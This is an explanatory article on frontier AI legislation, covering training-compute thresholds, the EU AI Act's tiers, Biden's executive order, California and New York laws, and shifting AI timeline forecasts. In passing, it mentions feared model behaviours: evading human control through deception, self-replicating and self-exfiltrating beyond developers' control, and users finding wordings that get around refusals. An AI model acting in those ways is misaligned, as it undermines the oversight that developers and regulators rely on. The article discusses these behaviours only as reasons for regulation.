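# Frontier AI legislation: laws written for highly capable models expected within a few years

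## Frontier models, training compute and AI timelines

Frontier AI legislation regulates the most capable general-purpose AI models, often ones that nobody has built yet. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, translating a contract and explaining a blood test, without being built for any of them in particular. Which models count as frontier changes as the technology improves. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far behind the frontier in 2026. Since 2023, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have adopted rules for frontier models, and members of the US Congress have proposed bills.

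A term whose meaning shifts over time is awkward in a statute. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reserves its strictest duties for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This describes the frontier well, but developers would struggle to apply it. They would need to know how their model compares with everyone else's, and to plan ahead they would need to know before the model is finished. Legislators have therefore added a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, and much of the argument about these laws concerns that threshold.

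### Rules for uses and rules for models

Most AI rules apply to a particular use of AI. For example, a law might require employers to check their CV-screening software for bias against women. The employer has to comply whichever model the software uses, and the rule covers only the decision about who gets an interview. A rule about the model itself applies to the company that trained it. It might require the company to test, before release, whether the model can break into computer networks on its own, even if nearly all customers will use it for homework and emails.

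*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) offers two reasons to regulate the model itself. Many capabilities, including hacking, can serve good or bad purposes, and people rely more heavily on more capable models, which raises the stakes when one fails. A practical reason is that the developer can test the model before anybody else has access, whereas breaking into a hospital's network is already a crime, and one more law against it will not deter somebody who means to do it. Critics answer that a model on a server harms no one and that the law should target the people who misuse it. This disagreement ran through the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047.

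### How to count training compute

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time as the model processes text, which developers first split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications.

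This total is easily confused with a computer's speed, partly because the abbreviation FLOPS often means operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Over a week, that adds up to about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. The thresholds in these laws are totals of this kind, added up over all the chips.

For language models there is a rule of thumb. If P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, then training compute C is roughly

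C ≈ 6 × P × D

The factor of six comes from two passes over each token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the training software calculates how to change each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about four. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, offers developers this formula to determine whether their models reach the AI Act's thresholds.

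Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good model to try it on because Meta published the inputs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the company's technical paper, the model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Hence

C ≈ 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

which is also the figure Meta gives. One can check it from the hardware side by multiplying the number of chips, the running time and the speed that each chip achieves in practice. Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, at about 400 trillion operations a second each. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 operations take roughly 67 days of uninterrupted running.

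Llama 3.1 405B was trained with almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but well under the 10^26 that California and New York use. It is therefore in the EU's strictest tier but not covered by California's law. Both thresholds date from late 2023, when every model on the market was below the higher one.

In a mixture-of-experts model, only a fraction of the parameters is used on each token, and the formula should count only that fraction. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists a model named Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active at a time, and 17 trillion training tokens. That makes 1.3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25 and lead to the wrong conclusion that the EU's strictest duties applied.

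People also disagree about which computation counts as training. The Commission includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) and the computation a developer uses to generate its own private training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning in 2024 usually added about 1% and developers repeat it many times. The Commission accepts any estimate accurate to within 30%, a margin equal to only about ten weeks of growth in training compute at the pace of recent years.

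### What more compute buys

Heim and Koessler report that the compute used to train leading models has grown about fourfold every year since 2010. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.1 × 10^23 training operations for OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and 2.5 × 10^24 for Google's PaLM, released in 2022. In 2024, Llama 3.1 405B took about 120 times as much compute to train as GPT-3.

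Companies pay for larger training runs because these have produced better models. Models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting text, and the errors shrink along a fairly smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Smaller errors have tended to come with better performance on practical tasks. Before training its 405B model, Meta trained a series of small models, none with more than 10^22 operations. It used these and some older Llama models to forecast the big model's score on ARC Challenge, a test of school science questions. The big model used 3,800 times the compute of the largest small one, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

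This regularity lets a legislator describe a model before it exists. A drafter in 2023 could not have listed or tested the models of 2026, but could write "any model trained with more than 10^26 operations" and have decent grounds for thinking that a model above that threshold would be more capable than anything then on sale. A developer can also work out before training begins whether a model will cross the threshold, since it has to plan for the chips anyway. Heim and Koessler count this among the main advantages of compute over capability tests, which can only be run once a model exists.

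Training compute is much less useful for predicting which abilities a model will have. A forecast can get a model's science-test score right without showing whether the model can help somebody make a pathogen. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, suited to picking out the models that deserve a closer look. Training methods that need less compute have since made it a less reliable proxy.

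### AI timelines

Whether a law arrives early or late depends on how fast AI improves. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, such as matching human experts at most tasks. Forecasters use different levels, so their dates are hard to compare, and tracking how one group's answers change over time is usually more informative.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, conducted in the autumn of 2023 while EU negotiators were settling the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. A similar survey one year earlier had given 2060. Thirteen years is a large shift in one year, but the answers also depended heavily on wording. When the question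 was about automating every occupation, which ought to be nearly the same thing, the date for a 50% chance was 2116.

On one of the survey's narrower questions, the researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem of the kind on the Millennium Prize list, which offers a million dollars for each of seven famous problems, but it took three. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes two such results: OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's model Claude and announced on 20 November.

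The AI Futures Project, the small forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", has kept an unusually full record of how its forecasts have changed. Its members Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland each give a median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they now define as AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. According to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 in November 2023 to 2028 by April 2025 and the end of 2030 in January 2026. Lifland's moved from 2038 in January 2024 to 2031 in April 2025, then back to 2035 in January 2026. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, then moved Kokotajlo's date for AI that can take over a company's programming earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

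The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They define this as AI so good at research that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. The group had published a forecast less than three months earlier, and under even the most aggressive version of its model, such an acceleration by November had less than a 4% chance. This is a good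 reason to think that progress had sped up, but also to be careful with the new dates, since the method behind the old ones missed badly within a single quarter. In the same post, the group says it favours a pause in frontier development.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached a similar conclusion by checking forecasts against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and the heads of AI companies slightly faster. There is no such agreement about the next few years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected other people's revised forecasts after the METR estimate and included a section on the many sceptics.

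### Drafting for models that do not exist yet

A frontier AI law takes roughly one to three years to pass and take effect. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the largest training runs use sixteen times as much compute after two years and sixty-four times as much after three. Expert forecasts can reverse direction in less time. Kokotajlo's forecast dates moved later and then earlier again between 2 August 2025, when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, and August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. Legislators therefore have to guess what models will be able to do when the law takes effect. The law burdens ordinary products if they guess too low, and if they guess too high or act too late, the models that worried them are already in use.

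Legislators have mostly dealt with this in three ways, often in the same law. They set a numerical trigger, give somebody the power to update it, and delay the start date.

The trigger can work fairly well as a forecast. If training compute grew fourfold a year from the level of Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, the largest models would pass 10^26 operations in about eight months. In February 2025, xAI released Grok 3 and OpenAI released GPT-4.5, both of which the research group Epoch AI estimates to be above that line. The number of models covered depends heavily on the threshold, though. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Epoch's count as of May 2026 of three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26.

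Updating which models and developers a law covers involves a choice between speed and democratic control. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models), and the strictest duties then apply to it. California's legislators considered a slower arrangement for SB 53, the state's 2025 law, but dropped it. The attorney general would have reported to them on dangerous smaller developers, and the rules would have reached those developers only if the legislature passed a new law.

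A delayed start gives companies time to comply and regulators time to hire and prepare. The European Commission conceded in its guidelines that the field of outside evaluators was still developing and that evaluators' methods might at first be inconsistent. Providers of models already on the market when the EU duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, three years after the EU AI Act entered into force. According to the AI Futures Project's November forecast, a superhuman AI researcher may well exist by then.

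The main measures up to the middle of 2026 are these:

| Measure | What happened | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | President Biden issued it in October 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Developers report to the government on models above 10^26 operations |
| EU AI Act | Entered into force in August 2024; duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Strictest duties above 10^25 operations, or by designation |
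| California SB 1047 | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations that cost at least $100 million to train |
| California SB 53 | Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025 | Models above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act | The legislature passed it in June 2025; Governor Hochul signed it that December | In its final form, the same compute and revenue figures as SB 53 |
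| Illinois SB 315 | Illinois approved it by mid-2026 | Similar to SB 53, with compulsory third-party evaluation |

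## 2023: Choosing a compute threshold for the next generation of models

On 16 May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief executive Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to regulate companies like his own. In his opening statement, reproduced in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he suggested that the government might license and test AI models "above a threshold of capabilities". He later proposed a new agency to do this, which would block models that could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy themselves onto computers outside the developer's control (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Altman told the senators that he wanted licensing because of what models would be able to do on the way to artificial general intelligence, not because of what they could already do.

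It was unclear how an official would recognise such a model. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Altman thought lawmakers could use computing power as the test but preferred that they use capabilities. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities worried him, Altman was reluctant to answer. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside Altman, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Senator Dick Durbin doubted that Congress could keep up with either approach, because he saw the Senate's purpose as slowing things down.

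In September, the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a short framework for a law. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models and could audit them. The senators gave GPT-4 as an example of such a model, so the framework would have covered a product already on sale. It set no numerical threshold, and Congress never passed it.

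### The argument for regulating models before release

A more detailed proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), had come out in July. It defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models (roughly, general-purpose models) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Its 24 authors did not think any existing model was that dangerous, but they thought regulators should assume that the next generation might be. They feared, for example, that such models could help a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, produce highly persuasive personalised disinformation, carry out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, or evade human control by deception.

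Anderljung and colleagues based the case for regulation on three problems, starting with unexpected capabilities. Scaling laws describe a model's average error, but a particular ability, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, can appear suddenly. Users also discover abilities after release. They found, for example, that models solve more problems when told to reason step by step. Some researchers had called the sudden jumps a mirage caused by all-or-nothing scoring, since the improvement looks gradual when answers get partial credit. Anderljung and colleagues replied that all-or-nothing results are often what people care about, since a self-driving car either crashes or it doesn't, and that nobody knows in advance which partial-credit score will predict the jump. I am inclined to think this reply is decisive for a legislator, because a smooth curve identified only afterwards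 doesn't help anyone decide which model to test.

The deployment problem is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is available. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around this. Proliferation makes the problem worse. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than can build one. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, users posted the parameters on several websites within a week, against Meta's terms. A law that applies only to hospitals and banks using AI would not cover somebody who has downloaded the model at home. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted rules that start during development.

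They proposed three building blocks:

- a process for writing and updating safety standards, with experts from outside the companies
- registration and reporting, so that regulators know what developers are training
- some means of making developers comply, from voluntary certification to fines or licences

They were more cautious about licences than Altman had been. They thought that requiring licences for the models of 2023 might be an excessive burden, and that a licensing regime could concentrate power in the companies that held licences. They also warned that industry might capture the regulator. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so readers could reasonably worry that industry had influenced the paper too.

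In an appendix on legal definitions, "Frontier AI Regulation" suggested covering any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and gave 10^26 operations as an example. The paper favored this approach because it was simple and because a developer able to pay for that much compute could also afford to comply. Models below the threshold could be exempt, which would reassure universities and small companies. But the paper made no firm recommendation, and it noted two weaknesses. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, so the threshold might have to fall over time. Someone could also take an openly released model from just below the threshold and train it past that point, which might call for light rules on releasing models trained with ten or a hundred times less compute than the threshold.

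### What Biden's executive order required

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the compute threshold legal force on 30 October. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" mostly by capability. Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters, works across many contexts, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's three examples are helping non-experts make or use weapons of mass destruction, automating hacking, and evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Anderljung and colleagues had used almost the same phrase, which suggests the drafters knew their paper.

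A definition like this is hard to apply to a model that a company is still planning. The order therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions and update them regularly. Until then, these interim thresholds applied:

| What the order covered | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| AI models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
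| Computing clusters | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second |

Developers had to tell the government about training runs that were planned or under way, and how they protected those runs against sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and who held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it do harm. Until the government had written its own guidance, these results had to include any tests the company had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication, among other things. Owners of large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power, even if they had not trained anything on them.

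The cluster threshold was high for its time, and reaching it would take about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. A cluster running at the threshold speed could complete 10^26 operations in under twelve days. CIO Dive also confused totals with speeds when it described the 10^26 threshold as a number of operations per second, which would be a million times the speed at which a cluster became reportable.

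The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, so far more developers can reach it. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, assuming a low rental price of $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100. At the same price but the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, the cost would be about $125 million. By either estimate, the 10^23 operations of the biological threshold would cost roughly $100,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could pay. According to MeriTalk, a senior official had told reporters that the order was "not going to catch AI systems trained by graduate students or even professors". That was true of general-purpose models, but not clearly true of biological ones.

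Biden's order did not forbid anyone to release a model. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry for national security. Experts interviewed in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) disagreed about what would happen if a company reported a dangerous model. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "totally unclear". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation expected the government to step in, perhaps by ordering the model deleted. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, thought the disclosure rule was already an aggressive use of the Act and that anything further would have a weaker legal basis.

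### Why 10^26, and how long it would last

Officials explained the threshold by comparing it with existing models. The White House wanted a line above GPT-4 and below the models that would follow it. The official whom MeriTalk quoted said the threshold would not catch any system on the market and was "a forward-looking action for the next generation of models". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who attended a briefing before the order came out, gave Henshall much the same account. In these explanations, neither claimed that danger begins at 10^26 operations.

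Henshall reported that no model had yet reached the threshold, and that Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, the most capable public model, had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. That was already above the 10^25 threshold that the EU would choose.

A threshold set this way contains a forecast, and one can work out its date. If M is the margin between today's largest model and the threshold, and g is the factor by which training compute grows each year, the number of years until a model reaches the threshold is

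t = ln(M) / ln(g)

Estimates of g, the yearly growth factor in training compute for frontier models, run from about four to five. At 4.5, a tenfold margin lasts ln(10) / ln(4.5) ≈ 1.5 years, and at 4 it lasts about 1.7. But a threshold of 10^26 operations was only five times GPT-4's training compute, a margin that lasts 13 or 14 months at these rates. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, a developer should have released a model above the threshold in the spring of 2024.

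The forecast was early by most of a year, since Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 did not come out until February 2025. But GPT-4 is a misleading starting point, because it used about eight times as much compute as Google's PaLM from the year before, roughly double the normal annual growth, and companies do not train a new largest model every few months. The formula is more useful for estimating how much time a drafter gains by raising the threshold. At 4.5 times a year, compute grows about 90-fold in three years, so a threshold meant to stay ahead of the market for that long would have had to be near 2 × 10^27. A tenfold error in the threshold changes the date when models reach it by only a year and a half.

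### The case for compute, and its limits

Heim and Koessler defended this kind of threshold in 2024. Developers know how much compute they will use before they start training, so a regulator can ask for better security beforehand. A high threshold also leaves out startups and academics, because training above it is so expensive, and the law doesn't need a separate exemption for them. Outsiders can check the figure too, since a cloud company can see how much compute a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or model. Biden's order drew on this when it told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report foreign customers' large training runs.

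Heim and Koessler also consider a compute threshold hard to evade. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists had warned in Henshall's article that companies might aim for similar performance while staying just under the threshold. Heim and Koessler answer that a company using the same methods with less compute would get a weaker model. If it finds a more efficient method instead, they regard that as ordinary technical progress. Their argument is convincing for a single training run, but later models showed that it is less reassuring for a regulator who has to keep the same threshold for several years.

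Their main reservation is that compute is linked to risk only indirectly. Compute correlates with prediction errors, prediction errors with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If, for illustration, each were 0.8 and each quantity affected only the next, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to carry out an attack and how well hospitals and power companies defend themselves.

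Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve as a first filter. Because compute is a crude measure, a law should demand little on that basis alone. A developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the government and examine the model closely, and the results should mostly determine which safeguards the model needs. A few precautions, such as protecting the weights, can start at the compute threshold if the developer may drop them once they prove unnecessary. Heim and Koessler compare this approach to US environmental rules, under which a certain concentration of a contaminant leads to a fuller risk assessment.

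KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* quotes one of the better-known objections to the 10^26 threshold. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer turned out to take that many operations. Under Biden's order, the developer would have had to file reports, so the objection is much stronger against a law that stops a company from training or releasing a model until it has permission.

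It is also hard to say whether a threshold should be raised or lowered over time. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it. But the computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. That is a reason to raise it, as is any evidence that the models above it are harmless.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

If compute is only the first filter, something else has to decide what happens next. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of threshold, which people often run together:

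| Threshold | Example | Main weakness | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Training took more than 10^26 operations | Only loosely related to harm | Picking out models to examine |
| Capability | The model can guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon | Needs good tests and a model to run them on | Deciding when a developer must add safeguards |
| Risk | Release would raise the chance of a biological attack by more than a set amount | Nobody can estimate the amount reliably | Helping to decide where capability thresholds belong |

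Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. Unlike an amount of compute or a test score, these figures directly specify how much risk society is willing to accept.

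For AI, however, risk estimates are still too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. Koessler and colleagues add that a company facing a strict limit would have a reason to produce artificially low estimates. They therefore recommend that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to help identify which capabilities would be too dangerous without further safeguards, and then make most decisions by testing for those capabilities. They want regulators to consider what level of risk is acceptable too, since a private company has little standing to decide that for the public.

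Altman's preference for capability thresholds was therefore reasonable, but a compute threshold was still needed because somebody has to decide which models to test before the test results exist. Biden's order used a definition based on capability and an interim trigger based on compute.

### Revocation and survival

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the federal reporting duty. Grok 3 and GPT-4.5, the kind of models the duty was designed for, came out the following month, although xAI and OpenAI had probably done much of the training while it was still in force.

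The White House set a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations in its 2023 executive order because no model on the market had reached it. California's SB 1047 used the same threshold in 2024, and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act kept it after the order was revoked. When Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, models above the threshold had been on the market for seven months.

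## 2021 to 2024: General-purpose models enter the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, following the pattern of EU product-safety law, which sets stricter requirements for more dangerous products. The proposal regulated AI systems according to their use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, and added no requirements for most others.

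General-purpose models fit this scheme badly because they have no particular use. Genna (2024) points out in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* that the proposal did not precisely address them. Suppose a start-up had built a CV-screening tool on GPT-3, which OpenAI began offering to developers in 2020. The start-up would have had to vouch for training data it had never seen, while OpenAI, which had chosen the data, would have had few or no duties.

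The Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, where the national governments sit, then had to agree on the text. Each adopts its own version, and they negotiate the differences with the Commission in meetings called trilogues. The governments take turns chairing the Council in six-month presidencies. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), a draft from the French presidency of early 2022 placed certain obligations on general-purpose AI that might be used in a high-risk system. The Czech presidency that followed wanted such AI to meet all the high-risk obligations.

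The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, according to a chronology from European Sources Online, a database of EU documents. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, too late to influence the text. So EU governments had started regulating general-purpose AI before ChatGPT made it famous, but only to close a gap in the rules for high-risk uses.

### The Parliament's article on foundation models

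The Parliament endorsed its version on 14 June 2023, by which time ChatGPT was widely known. Article 28b of that version introduced the term "foundation model" into the Act and gave developers obligations that applied however their models were eventually used. Before releasing a foundation model, a developer would have had to look for and reduce foreseeable risks, check its data sources and register the model in an EU database. Developers of generative models would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

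Article 28b had no compute threshold, so a small company's foundation model would have been subject to the same requirements as GPT-4. By autumn, negotiators were leaning towards a system of tiers, with stricter requirements only for the most powerful models.

Technology companies lobbied hard against both versions. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) draws on internal documents to argue that the companies had privileged access to senior officials and used it, with help from large member states, to weaken the rules for foundation models. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so its account is partisan, but it fits the events of November 2023 fairly well.

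### The French, German and Italian paper

The talks broke down on Friday 10 November, when France, Germany and Italy refused to accept binding rules for foundation models. The Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he would have given the law a 10% chance at best.

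About a week later, the three governments set out their position in a joint paper, described in Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) and Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of what they called untested norms. Each developer would publish a data sheet about its model, with the intended uses and the results of bias studies. According to the Brussels news service Agence Europe, the codes would follow principles that the G7 countries had agreed in the Hiroshima AI Process, their talks on advanced AI, and a European body would draw up guidelines. Although the self-regulation was called mandatory, there would be no penalties at first.

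The governments argued that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology", as TechInformed quoted them. IBM's Christina Montgomery had told the US Senate much the same in May. The argument is more convincing for a CV-screening tool, where the harm depends on how an employer uses it, than for faults that arise in training. A start-up that builds on GPT-4 can test its own product, but it can't remove information about pathogens from the model or inspect OpenAI's data. The paper's approach would have applied the binding rules to the start-up and a code of conduct to OpenAI.

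The French and German governments also had companies to protect. Mistral, a Paris start-up only a few months old, and Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, were Europe's best-known developers of language models. The two governments argued that the proposed rules would hurt companies like Mistral. One of Mistral's advisers, Cédric O, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022.

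The worry had some basis while Article 28b covered every foundation model, but little once negotiators were considering tiers. Mistral's first model, released in September 2023, had about 7 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb that training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, Mistral would have had to train it on roughly 240 trillion tokens to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations that negotiators eventually chose. That is fifteen times as many tokens as Meta later used for Llama 3.1 405B.

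Daniel Privitera, head of the Center for AI Risks and Impacts, argued in Visser's interview *AI Act* (2023) for strict rules that applied only to the strongest models. He thought that exempting foundation models altogether would hurt Europe by letting American developers write their own rules. A group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November that people would regard a weakened or failed Act as a historic failure. Agence Europe reported that Amnesty International told the three governments not to jeopardise the law by giving in to the technology industry. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) attributed the deadlock to industry pressure.

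### The December compromise

Spain, which held the Council presidency, had to find wording that both the Parliament and the larger governments could accept. Members of the Parliament suggested sorting models by criteria that the EU could update as the technology changed. France, Germany and Italy still did not support the Spanish approach days before the last trilogue, according to Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models*.

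The last trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December. Agence Europe reported that negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models within the first 22 hours. They agreed on the whole Act on the night of 8 December. The Parliament got binding duties for all general-purpose models and stricter duties for the most capable. France, Germany and Italy got a threshold high enough to keep their own companies out of the upper tier. The Act also kept codes as a way for developers to show that they comply.

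Carme Artigas, the Spanish secretary of state who negotiated for the Council, said that Mistral would probably not have to meet the controls for now because it was still in the research and development phase (Fortune, 2023). Since Mistral had already released a model, its modest size seems a better explanation.

The argument went on until the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. The Parliament adopted it on 13 March and the Council on 21 May.

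### Article 53: duties for every general-purpose model

The final Act uses "general-purpose AI model" instead of "foundation model". One of its recitals (explanatory passages that guide how courts read a law) suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, is general enough to count. Under Article 53, a developer that puts such a model on the EU market must do four things, wherever the company is based:

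- keep technical documentation of training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to regulators on request
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its limits and meet their own duties
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for rights holders who have reserved their rights
- publish a summary of the content used for training

The second duty addresses the problem the CV-screening start-up faced under the 2021 proposal. Developers are exempt from the first two duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use, unless the model poses systemic risk.

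### Articles 51 and 52: which models pose systemic risk

The upper tier is for models with the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have them. Developers and regulators can also use benchmarks and other technical tools to show that a model has them. The Commission can place a model in the tier on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

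Annex XIII gives the Commission seven criteria for those decisions. The first three are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the amount of training compute. The next two are the kinds of input and output, such as biological sequences, and performance on benchmarks, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The last two are the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered end users. The Act presumes a high reach once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Biden's executive order set a separate compute threshold for biological models, whereas the EU left them to the Commission's judgement.

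Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B shows why the second trigger is important. At the speed Meta reported, the run would have passed 10^25 operations after about 18 days, but Meta had planned from the start to use almost four times that many. A developer in that position has to notify the Commission before training has properly begun. In its Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the Commission accordingly expects discussions with developers to start early in development.

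When notifying the Commission, the developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For instance, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might have turned out mediocre. The burden of proof is on the developer, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays in the upper tier. If the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the tier and keep it up to date.

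Lawyers disagree about what such a rebuttal has to disprove. Article 51 classifies models by capability, but Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or its foreseeable harm to health, security, rights or society as a whole. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model belongs in the upper tier only if it has high-impact capabilities and also poses systemic risk as Article 3 defines it. On that reading, a very capable model that hardly anyone can use or misuse might fall outside the upper tier. The rebuttal clause supports this reading, since it would have little purpose if capability alone determined a model's tier.

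### Article 55: duties for models with systemic risk

Developers in the upper tier have four further duties under Article 55. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including attacks meant to find its weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including any that come from the model's development. They must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

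Developers should carry out the evaluations particularly before a model first goes on the market, according to the passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*. But they do not need a licence or prior approval, which the scheme Altman proposed to the Senate would have required. CSIS notes that the Act does not require an outside evaluator either. Developers can show that they meet their duties by following a code of practice, the only part of the three-country paper that reached the final law. Those who don't sign a code must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying.

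### Why the negotiators chose 10^25

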